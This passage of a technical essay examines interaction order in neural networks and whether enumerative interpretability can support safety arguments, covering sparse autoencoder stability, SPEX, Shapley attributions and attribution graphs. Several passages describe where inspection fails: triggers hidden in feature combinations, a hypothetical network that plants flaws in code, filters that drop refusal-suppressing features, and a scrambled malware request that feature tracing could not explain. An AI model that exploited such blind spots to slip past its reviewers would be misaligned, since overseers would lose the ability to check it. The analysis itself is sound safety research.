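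If single effects simply add up, SAR₁ is zero. The order is also well defined here because the experimenter can produce every combination of latents, including those that never occur in ordinary text.

The residual can be small even when the interaction is considerable. In the two-drug example, the drops of 0, 10, 5 and 22 have a variance of 66.7. The best additive model is wrong by 1.75 in each case, for a mean squared error of 3.06, so SAR₁ is about 0.046. Yet the interaction accounted for 7 points of the 22-point drop when the patient took both drugs.

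To see whether SAE latents are special, Ma and colleagues compared them with rotations. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. The rest of the network is unchanged, so any difference in the residual comes from the choice of units. They tried eight random rotations for each of 100 prompts in 18 settings, which pair three language models with six behaviours. The table shows some of the widest and narrowest gaps and a more typical one.

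| Model and behaviour | SAR₁, SAE latents | SAR₁, rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gendered pronouns | 0.024 | 0.141 |
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Gemma-3 4B, copying a name | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3 4B, finding the indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The SAE latents had a lower median residual than the random mixtures in all 18 settings. The median ratio was about two, although the last row is nearly a tie. This is the best evidence in these studies that learned latents are more than a convenient way to label directions, because SAE training never uses the model's later behaviour. If the latents were arbitrary, their effects should add up no better than those of random mixtures.

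But random mixtures are a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show how well neurons would do, or a rotation chosen to make the residual small. It also doesn't single out one SAE. Six SAEs trained on the same layer of a smaller Gemma model had different residuals, and their reconstruction errors poorly predicted how often a sum of single effects gave the wrong direction for a change in behaviour.

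Single effects alone put the combinations in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. Adding the 120 pair terms helped in every setting and raised the average to 0.996. Replacing them with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse predictions in all 18 settings, which suggests that the improvement came from pairs and not just from a more flexible model.

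The residual also depends on the layer. On a name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, it fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. Part of this decline is unavoidable because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer, and random rotations mostly showed the same decline. A low order in late latents is therefore weak evidence about the computation as a whole.

The experiments involve few latents and fairly small changes. Almost any smooth function looks additive if its inputs change little enough. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. The residual tended to rise with more latents. When one model compared numbers, for example, it rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20.

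An experiment with larger changes gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions at 16 different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. For law questions, adding pairs increased the error on new combinations of directions. With only 100 questions per subject, the pair model was probably fitting noise.

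### Would a large enough dictionary be unique?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical features may exist after all. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that the directions are distinct enough to recover the latents from the activation, and that every combination of K latents occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary describes all the activations exactly with a smaller K, and that any dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

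The coloured shapes violate this theorem's assumptions, so they don't refute it. Red and blue never occur together, so not every combination of two latents appears. The nine composites also work only if the strengths are fixed. If one picture is three parts blue and one part square, and another is one part blue and three parts square, no single "blue square" direction can reproduce both. Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how freely the model's features combine, which nobody knows.

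Real SAEs are approximate and smaller than M, so Peng and colleagues also prove that such an SAE should still recover the most common atoms. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, which are directions that carry a lot of variance, shared almost none in most cases.

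They also found latents that disappeared and came back. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the closest match to that latent was active on only 24% of them, because "ab" now had its own latent. With 131,072, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the "ab" latent and was active on 95% of those words. The drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once, so the limit on active latents may matter more here than dictionary size.

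On Peng and colleagues' account, small dictionaries contain mixtures, or "molecules", and larger ones separate them into atoms. Leask and colleagues had described the reverse, with large dictionaries containing mixtures of what was in the small ones. Both groups wrote the directions of one dictionary as sums of directions from another, but that alone can't show which directions are the atoms. For example, the sum and difference of two variables are mixtures of those variables, which can themselves be written as mixtures of the sum and difference. The two groups also studied different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test their theory on the internal layers of a model that generates text.

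Even if the theory is right, it doesn't quite fix the interaction order. When one feature always accompanies another, as "animal" accompanies "dog", Peng and colleagues show that the directions are no longer unique. One can replace the strength of "animal" by

animal + λ × dog

for any λ of zero or more, and adjust the direction for "dog" to compensate. The same latents are active on the same texts, and the reconstruction is identical. But if the output is the square of this new latent, it has order one in the new units, while in the old ones it contains the product 2λ × animal × dog and has order two.

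A fixed list of directions doesn't guarantee a unique set of active latents, either. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", it can describe the same activation with two latents or with one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The paper also gives conditions that nearly rule this out, mainly that directions which occur together are close to perpendicular.

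### What changes between training runs

The simplest test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE again from a different random start. Estimates of how closely the two runs match vary widely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match of about 30% for large SAEs, but reports 93% for one with only 15 latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their random start. About 52% of the latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, with a close match in at most 5%. More training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, which still made up about 8% after ten billion tokens. An older type of SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of fixing the number of active latents,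 had hardly any unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well.

The stable latents are the better candidates for real units. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability is also less likely than a readable description to arise by chance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how well a description predicts when a latent is active, and found that SAEs for language models with random weights often scored similarly to SAEs for trained models. But when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared.

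The unstable latents weren't just noise, because although they rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned nearly the same subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while a latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Each run produces its own set of axes within such a plane, and whether an output is additive may depend on which set it is.

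One way around this is to treat the whole subspace as one unit, much as BagNet treats a patch of pixels. The order then no longer depends on the axes within the subspace, but it leaves out any interactions inside the unit, as it does with patches.

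## Do measurements of interactions depend on the units the analyst picks?

Yes, and they also depend on what the analyst puts in place of a missing unit. BagNet limits interactions by design, but most networks have no such limit, so researchers have to measure interactions from outside. They hide parts of an input, run the trained network again and compare the outputs. Let v(S) be the output when the units in a set S keep their values and every other unit gets a replacement value. The joint effect of units i and j is then the same alternating sum as for the two drugs:

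Δ(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The analyst decides whether i and j are pixels, patches, words or sentences, which contexts S to try, and which values replace the hidden units.

### Context size is not interaction order

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging this joint effect over all contexts that contain exactly m other units. They call the result the multi-order interaction of order m. "Order" here means the size of the context, not the number of units in a term.

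The two meanings of "order" can give different numbers even in simple cases, so a strong interaction "of order 250" need not involve 250 units. Drugs A and B have a joint effect of 7 when the patient takes nothing else and 20 − 14 − 9 + 4 = 1 when the patient also takes C. Their multi-order interaction is therefore 7 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1, while the function has interaction order three. If the output is the product of two on–off units, their multi-order interaction is 1 at every m, although the interaction order is two. If the output is the product of three of n such units, the multi-order interaction of any two of those three is m/(n − 2), the probability that a random context of m other units includes the third.

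*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) measured these averages in image classifiers and in small networks for tabular data. The averages were large when the context held less than a tenth of the units or more than nine tenths, and small when it held about half. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found the same U-shaped curve in transformers for images and text and in networks for 3D shapes. The paper calls the dip in the middle an interaction bottleneck.

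Using single pixels would have taken too much computation, so the 2021 study divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and used only pairs at most two patches apart. The 2025 paper varies the network, the dataset and the stage of training, but its main text doesn't compare patch sizes on the same images. A patch in a 16 × 16 grid is 14 pixels wide on ImageNet and two pixels wide on CIFAR-10. The dip appears on both datasets, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't depend on patch size, because the networks and images differ too.

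Their own theory suggests that the number of units matters. Under an assumption about the gradients in training, they prove that the learning signal for context size m is proportional to

(n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m)

With 16 units, the signal at m = 7 is about 0.009 times the signal at m = 0. With 256 units, the signal at the middle order is about 10⁻³⁸ times the signal at m = 0. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replaced n, the number of units, with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features.

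A small average also doesn't show that the joint effects are small, because positive and negative effects can cancel across contexts. This can't happen at m = 0, where there is only one context, but near the middle of m's range there are an enormous number.

The context sizes a network relies on seem to matter in practice. When Deng and colleagues trained networks to favour small, medium or large contexts, accuracy on normal images changed by no more than about one point. But when an attacker altered the inputs of an eight-layer network for census data, the version that favoured small contexts was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary version and 2.0% for the large-context version.

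### Interactions among words and sentences

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) counts the units in a term, so its "degree" matches interaction order. It writes the output for one text as a weighted sum of parities, as in the analysis of bits, with each bit recording whether a unit is hidden. A long text has too many groups of words to estimate every weight, so SPEX relies on most weights being close to zero. It hides words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, so that each large weight leaves a signature that identifies its group. For 1,000 words, this takes about 43,000 runs of the network.

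The table shows how well the result predicts the output when random units are hidden. R² is the share of variance explained, so 1 − R² corresponds to the residual of Ma and colleagues. The additive model is a regression on single units.

| Task and unit | Units per text | R², additive | R², SPEX | Average number of SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
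| Film reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| Questions about a paragraph, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
| Questions about a paragraph, words | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| Questions about several articles, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| Questions about several articles, sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX needs fewer terms than the reviews have words. A person could read 82 terms in an afternoon, but they leave 29% of the variance unexplained.

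Most groups that SPEX finds contain fewer than five units, partly because Kang and colleagues tuned the code to groups of up to about five after seeing that larger ones were rare. The unexplained variance could come from larger groups or from many small ones that SPEX missed.

On the shortest texts, they could also fit every group up to a given size. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² rose from 0.84 with single words to 0.96 with pairs, 0.99 with triples and 1.00 with groups of four. For texts of 8 to 15 sentences, the same group sizes gave 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84. Sentences therefore needed higher orders than words, although one might expect larger units to need lower orders. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size, because the sentence results come from a harder task and a different network.

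In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds an interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that score single words credit each of them with positive sentiment. The interaction has order two when the units are words. It would have order one if "never fails" were a single unit, and it would be part of the sentence's own effect if the units were sentences. In another example, with sentences as the units, SPEX finds a single interaction of order three among the three sentences, out of 128, that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

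The agreement with human labels is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the annotators marked a flat set of items and did not say how they combine. The score that Kang and colleagues use measures only whether the units in a group were marked, so a method that listed marked sentences one at a time could also score perfectly. The 2026 paper adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets.

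In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. They noticed that large weights tend to be nested, so if a group of three words has a large weight, the pairs inside it usually do too. Because ensembles of decision trees are good at learning nested interactions, ProxySPEX trains one to imitate the network on texts with some units hidden, then extracts the weights from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full list on film reviews and on images with captions.

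Some of this nesting comes from the choice of parities. Suppose an output is 1 if three words are all visible and 0 otherwise. Written in parities, it has eight weights of size 1/8, one for every subset of the three words. A harmful effect that needs three features together would therefore also affect the single-unit weights, provided all three features occur in the text under study. Neither method can detect a trigger phrase that is absent from the text. Butler and colleagues also found that their trees do poorly on artificial functions with terms of order five and no smaller terms inside them.

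The units don't have to be parts of the input. In one experiment, Butler and colleagues used attention heads, the parallel attention steps within a transformer's layer, and switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers. In another experiment, the units were the 50,000 training images of a classifier, and the output was its score after training on a subset of them. A low interaction order among training images is not evidence about the order among pixels.

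### What replaces a hidden unit

Even with fixed units, the replacement value can change the result. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂ and receives the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5.

| Replacements for x₁ and x₂ | Both kept | Only x₁ kept | Only x₂ kept | Neither kept | Measured interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 and 4 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
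| 4 and 4 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 16 | −1 |

If the replacements are b₁ and b₂, the measured interaction is (3 − b₁)(5 − b₂). It can be large, zero or negative, although the network and the input are the same in every row. In the third row it is zero because the replacement for x₁ equals its original value, so hiding x₁ changes nothing. Similarly, an analyst who covers a patch of grey road with average grey changes little in the image.

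The studies differ in how they replace hidden parts of the input. Deng and colleagues fill a hidden image patch with the average pixel value over many images. Kang and colleagues blur the patch, and for text they use a marker for an unknown word. Brendel and Bethge's masking test filled each square with its own average colour. The interaction sizes in these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

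Fixed replacements can hide an interaction, but they can't create one in an additive function, because its alternating sums are always zero. More generally, if a function is a sum of terms with at most k units each, replacing units one by one with fixed values can't produce a term with more than k units. So a clearly measured interaction among three words is good evidence that the network's order in words is at least three, while a measurement of zero is much weaker evidence that there is no interaction.

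This safeguard fails if the replacement depends on the units that remain visible. Some analysts fill in the most likely value given the rest of the input, to avoid showing the network unrealistic combinations. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each average 0 over the data, and the network computes x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 with both visible, and still 2 with only one visible, because the analyst correctly guesses the other. With neither visible, the output is 0. The measured interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, although the network is additive.

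### Binning a column

Similar problems affect attributions, which give each unit a single score. A Shapley attribution switches the units on one at a time, in every possible sequence, and scores each unit by the average change in output when it is switched on. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with all units switched off. SHAP is the most widely used software for computing these scores. LIME instead fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input.

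In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed how the data described age while keeping an income classifier fixed. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. After the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. A lender could use this to hide the influence of age. In other tests, age moved by as many as 20 places, but some of the paper's results come from classifiers retrained after the data changed.

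Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, checked how much of such a change is noise. SHAP and LIME both involve random sampling, so their scores change a little when rerun. Patel trained one classifier on census data, sorted ages into three, five or ten bins in two different ways, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. The typical change in SHAP's score for age was 2.4 to 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP. The typical change in LIME's score exceeded the rerun noise in only two of the six settings.

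Binning hardly changed the ranking of features. The median correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both explainers, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the fall from first to fifth place that Hwang and colleagues report, which concerns one person. With three bins of equal width, age moved by at least one place for 80% of Patel's cases under SHAP. Someone who wants a rough list of important features can probably ignore the binning, but it has to be considered when defending a decision about one applicant.

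Patel also proves that, for SHAP, binning the ages amounts to explaining the original classifier on a different input with different replacement values. With the three equal-width bins, everyone younger than about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old. It is hard to separate the choice of representation from the choice of replacement values in such an experiment.

Attributions don't determine interaction order, so a change in attributions doesn't imply a change in order. For example, the two drugs together lower blood pressure by 22, and Shapley attribution gives 13.5 to A and 8.5 to B, splitting the interaction of 7 equally. The additive function 13.5a + 8.5b, which has no interaction, would get the same scores.

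The order of an interaction is more stable under this kind of re-encoding. Binning one column replaces xᵢ with q(xᵢ) wherever it occurs, so a term that depended on two columns still depends on at most two. Binning can therefore lower the order but never raise it, and a reversible change to a single column, such as from years to months, leaves the order unchanged. An encoder can raise the order only by mixing columns, such as by taking sums and differences.

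The measured size of an interaction is less stable. After Patel's coarsest binning, the classifier receives the value 29.2 for both a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old, so an analyst who compares the two will find no interaction between age and any other feature.

### Measuring one input at several unit sizes

Kang and colleagues use words for some tasks and sentences for others, but they don't report both for the same text. A more robust study would use one text and one network, hide words, then phrases, then whole sentences, and report R² for each interaction order at each unit size.

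Grouping words into sentences never raises the order of an interaction, so an interaction among three sentences implies an order of at least three in words. But an interaction among three words can have a lower order in sentences, or disappear. Suppose the output is 1 when "good" is visible, "not" is hidden and "film" is visible in the next sentence, and 0 otherwise. This has order three in words. If "not" and "good" are in the same sentence, an analyst who hides whole sentences always hides or keeps both, so the output is always 0 and there seems to be no interaction.

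The study should also repeat the measurement with several replacement values, rerun it unchanged to get a noise level like Patel's, and state the largest group the method could have found. Random groupings would be a useful control, like the random rotations of SAE latents. If phrases gave a much lower order than random groups of the same number of words, that would be some evidence that phrases are natural units for that network. Otherwise, the low order might simply come from having fewer units.

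## Which representation should a safety argument by enumeration use?

Anyone making a safety argument by enumeration should count interactions in the same units they list, and also check how the network computes those units from its input. No single representation is enough, because reviewers can't make sense of most terms in raw inputs or tokens, even though these leave nothing out. Concepts and internal features are easier to read but miss some of what the network does.

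### The premises

Spelled out, the argument for enumerative safety goes roughly like this:

1. The list contains every unit that can affect the network's behaviour.
2. Reviewers understand what each unit does on its own.
3. Any harmful behaviour depends on a combination of at most k units.
4. Reviewers have checked every combination of up to k units and found none that causes harm.
5. Therefore the network is safe.

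The conclusion follows only if "unit" means the same thing in every line, so it doesn't follow if the list is of features and k was measured in words or patches. Kang and colleagues found that most interacting groups of words contain fewer than five words, but this doesn't show that someone reviewing features can stop at groups of four. The mistake is easy to make because statisticians use "feature" for the columns of a table and interpretability researchers use it for directions inside a network.

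Suppose a language model's score for a harmful reply rises by a fixed amount each time the prompt mentions a certain bank, whose name is a single token. This behaviour has order one in token positions. But the network may have no separate feature for the name. If the features for "bank", "Swiss" and "family business" are all active on this name and never together on any other token, the behaviour depends on the product of the three and has order three in features. A reviewer who had read that the order was one, and so checked features one at a time, would miss the behaviour.

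The opposite mismatch only wastes effort, as when a reviewer checks pairs of features even though "never fails" has its own feature. The bounds that relate raw order to unit order for patches don't apply here, because features are not groups of tokens.

### Four candidates

Raw inputs are the safest choice for completeness. A network that classifies images of 224 × 224 pixels receives 150,528 colour values and nothing else, so every possible image is a setting of those values. The values form about 11.3 billion pairs, and the term for each pair is a table of 65,536 numbers. A computer could produce such a table, but nobody could say whether a joint effect of the red value in one pixel and the blue value in another is dangerous. The order of the interactions would also be far higher than two.

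With patches, the list can be very short. BagNet applies the same function everywhere in the image, so a reviewer has only one function per class to check. But a patch of 33 × 33 pixels has 3,267 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³²⁶⁷ possible patches, or about 10⁷⁸⁶⁸, which is too many to check one by one. The function is also a deep network, so a reviewer can't work out what it does with them by reading it.

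Tokens are better for enumeration because a vocabulary is finite and people can read it. A term that depends on one token is a list of perhaps 50,000 numbers, which a reviewer could sort and skim in a day. But a term that depends on five tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible inputs. At a billion inputs per second, a program would need about ten million years to check one such term, and there would be many of them.

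Named concepts have the reverse problem. A doctor can judge a term that combines "bone spur" with another clinical finding, as long as the scores mean what their names suggest, which concept leakage can prevent. But a list of dangerous concepts covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and part of the appeal of enumeration was that it might also catch the others. Concept encoders also do badly on unfamiliar inputs. An encoder trained on birds will give a photograph of a car some score for "striped wing", with no indication that the concept doesn't apply.

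Enumerative safety proposes to list internal features, so the list and the interaction order can at least refer to the same units. But these features are not unique, as the comparisons of dictionaries and training runs showed, and the list would be incomplete. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations at one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A list of their features would therefore leave out up to 35% of that variance, along with anything that other layers compute and this one doesn't carry.

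A feature's label may also fail to describe most of the text that activates the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. A reviewer who approved this feature as a harmless one about a landmark would have approved many activations without looking at them.

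The difficulties grow on unfamiliar inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back to the words of the request, they found almost only reconstruction error there, which is the part of the activations that their features don't capture. They had partly expected this because the prompt was unlike ordinary text, but people who want to misuse a model will write such prompts on purpose.

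| Representation | Is the list complete? | Can a person check one term? | Is the list stable? | Does it cover unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Yes | Only as numbers without a clear meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Patches | Yes | No | Yes, for a given patch size | Yes |
| Tokens | Yes | Yes for single tokens, rarely for larger groups | Yes, for a given tokeniser | Yes |
| Named concepts | No | Yes, if there is no leakage | The names are, the scores may not be | Doubtful |
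| Internal features | Not so far | Roughly | Partly | Doubtful |

### Counting stage by stage

An accurate label for a feature can leave open the important question of how the network computes it. For example, learning that a network has an Arabic feature tells us where the network stores the result of recognising Arabic, but not how it reaches that result. A feature that responds only to Arabic letters would also be active on Persian, which uses nearly the same alphabet, and would miss Arabic typed in Latin letters. A feature that responds to Arabic grammar might do neither. The two would look the same on ordinary Arabic text, so they would probably get the same label. The same problem arises with a feature for "request to build a weapon", where the difference could determine whether a scrambled request goes undetected.

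A feature's label is good enough for finding problems. If a feature for insecure code becomes active while a model writes a payment system, somebody should look at the code, however the feature works. But the label doesn't help an argument meant to rule problems out. For that, it is better to trace how the network computes the feature from earlier features, and those from still earlier ones, back to the tokens, which are fixed and which people can read.

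This suggests a layered count. Write the network as a chain of L stages,

f(x) = g_L(… g₂(g₁(x)) …)

where the units of each stage are functions of the units of the stage before. Instead of one interaction order for the whole network, there is then one for each stage, counted in the units that the stage receives.

Separate tables for a network's intermediate units can have far fewer entries in total than a single table over its inputs. The parity of 16 bits has order 16, and a complete table for it has 65,536 entries. But a network could compute it in four stages of units that each take the XOR of two bits, with eight units in the first stage, then four, then two, and finally one. Each of these 15 units has order two in its own inputs and a table of four entries, so a reviewer would have to read 60 entries in total.

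The full parity still has order 16. If every unit depends on at most d units in the previous stage, the output of L stages can depend jointly on up to dᴸ inputs, which here is 2⁴ = 16. The premise about combinations of at most k units therefore has to hold at each stage but need not hold for the network as a whole.

Layering can also reveal a hidden combination. The network described earlier plants a flaw only when three features are active together: the request for code, the missing review, and the company's name. If it first combines the request and the missing review into a unit for "unreviewed coding", and then combines that unit with the company's name, the harmful effect appears in a pair at the second stage.

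However, reviewers can approve every stage without understanding the whole. For example, they could approve the 15 XOR units one by one without learning that together they compute a parity. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and how they interact, and testing those descriptions. Even a finished list leaves most of that work undone. The strongest version of the complaint that enumeration ignores composition is that a competent network probably reuses general procedures that no single entry in the list describes. The layered count addresses part of this complaint because reviewers also check the connections between units, but they would still have to recognise the procedures.

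Ameisen and colleagues have come closest to such a count in a large model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a transformer's MLP layers (the layers between the attention steps) compute. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones, so researchers can trace the links between features. For a given prompt, these links form an attribution graph from the tokens to the output. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations.

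With attention held fixed, the input to each feature in such a graph is a weighted sum of earlier features, and the feature becomes active if the sum is high enough. This makes features cheaper to describe than their order suggests. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

max(0, a + b + c − 2) = abc

which has order three. A general function of three on–off units has up to seven terms besides the constant, but a reviewer can understand this one from three weights and a threshold. At stages like this, it is easier to check connections than groups of interacting units.

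Fixing the attention leaves out a step, though. Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not why the model attended to that word. How strongly one position attends to another depends on products of a feature at the first position and a feature at the second, so this step has to be checked pair by pair. Ameisen and colleagues expect the number of pairs to be a serious obstacle.

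### The inspection budget

The total cost of a layered check is

cost = T₁c₁ + T₂c₂ + … + T_Lc_L

where T is the number of terms or connections at a stage and c is the cost of checking one of them. Coarse units make T small and c large, as with BagNet, where a single function covers 10⁷⁸⁶⁸ patches. Fine units do the opposite. A fair comparison between representations has to include both factors, and it also has to include the stages that compute the units.

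For a dictionary of 34 million features, T is about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ if every pair counts. At one minute per pair, one reviewer would need about 1.1 billion years. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Leaving them out reduces the number of pairs to about 6.9 × 10¹³.

The reviewer could be an AI model. If it could check each pair for a hundredth of a cent, checking the remaining pairs would cost about $6.9 billion, which is a large but not absurd amount. Olah expects that AI may have to do much of this work, but would prefer that people do it if they can, because it is unclear why anyone should trust the model doing the audit.

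Few features are active at once, which reduces the count much further. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and 300 features form only 44,850 pairs. Even if no pair occurred twice, ten million such tokens would contain fewer than 1% of the pairs of live features. One could therefore check only the pairs that occur.

This shortcut is dangerous in a safety argument because it limits the check to the inputs in the sample, and the combinations it leaves out are the ones that might contain a rare trigger or that a clever attacker would use. The sample provides no evidence about those combinations, just as the data from the hospital that never gave drug B alone provide no evidence about the effect of B alone.

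Ameisen and colleagues had a good reason to use joint activity anyway. When millions of features share the same activations, nearly every feature has some connection to every other, and many strong connections have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together. To filter these out, they multiplied the weight V of a connection from feature i to feature j by a measure of joint activity:

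V × (average of aᵢaⱼ)/(average of aⱼ)

where a is a feature's activation. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense to them.

But the filter also removes connections that work by suppression. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer", and features for well-known names switch them off. If the suppression always succeeds, the two kinds of feature are never active together. The average of aᵢaⱼ is then zero, and so is the filtered weight, even if V is large. A feature that switched off a model's refusals could be missing from the list for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest it may be hard to avoid.

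Sparse weights are a more reliable way to save work than sparse activity, because a connection with a weight of zero has no effect, whatever the input. If each of 34 million features had only ten incoming connections, there would be 340 million connections to check. That would take one reviewer about 650 years, or 1,000 reviewers less than a year. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. For a model of a given size, more zeros made the circuits smaller and easier to understand but also made the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off.

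Another way to shorten the list is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into 38,912 simple pieces, called subcomponents. The subcomponents and a remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so in this sense the list is complete by construction. About 10,000 subcomponents had a noticeable effect, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. In one attention layer, 15 of the subcomponents with a noticeable effect help compute queries and 48 help compute keys. This gives 720 query-key pairs, which a person could check in a few days.

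| What the reviewer checks | Number | Time at one minute each | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 34 million features | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 billion years | All that the features describe correctly |
| Pairs of features that are not dead | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 131 million years | Those like the sample text |
| Pairs among 300 features active on one token | 44,850 | 31 days | That token in that context |
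| Connections, if each of 34 million features had ten | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 650 years | All that the features describe correctly |
| Pairs of live subcomponents in the model of Braun and colleagues | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 95 years | Those like the sample text |

The last row looks almost manageable, but the model has only 67 million parameters. The number of live pieces stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, whereas the transcoders they tested split their features as the dictionary grew. This is encouraging, though the runs may still have found different pieces.

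One can also try to keep only the part of a network that matters for a given output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the head of a language model's output distribution, meaning the most likely next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues cut an attribution graph for an acronym from 236 nodes to 55, and its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. This trade-off is worthwhile for understanding how the model forms acronyms, but not for a safety argument that has to account for everything, because a harmful output may be unlikely and may depend on the nodes that were cut.

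### Errors across stages

A layered argument is only as good as its descriptions of the stages, and small errors in them can add up. Let ε be the largest error that the description of a stage makes on any input, and let K be the largest factor by which a stage can magnify a difference in what it receives. The error at the end of the chain is then at most

ε_L + K_L ε_{L−1} + K_L K_{L−1} ε_{L−2} + …

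With 18 stages and an error of 0.01 at each, the total error is at most 0.18 if no stage magnifies differences. If every stage can magnify them 1.5 times, the limit rises to about 30. This is a worst case, and in practice some errors will cancel. But the guarantee also requires a limit on ε that holds for every possible input, and researchers usually measure only the average error on ordinary text.

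The errors seem to accumulate in practice. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their features and ran the result by itself. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They had excluded cases in which the original was at least 80% confident, so the figure for all text would probably be higher. Still, a reviewer who checked every feature of the replacement would have checked a model that often behaves differently from the one in use.

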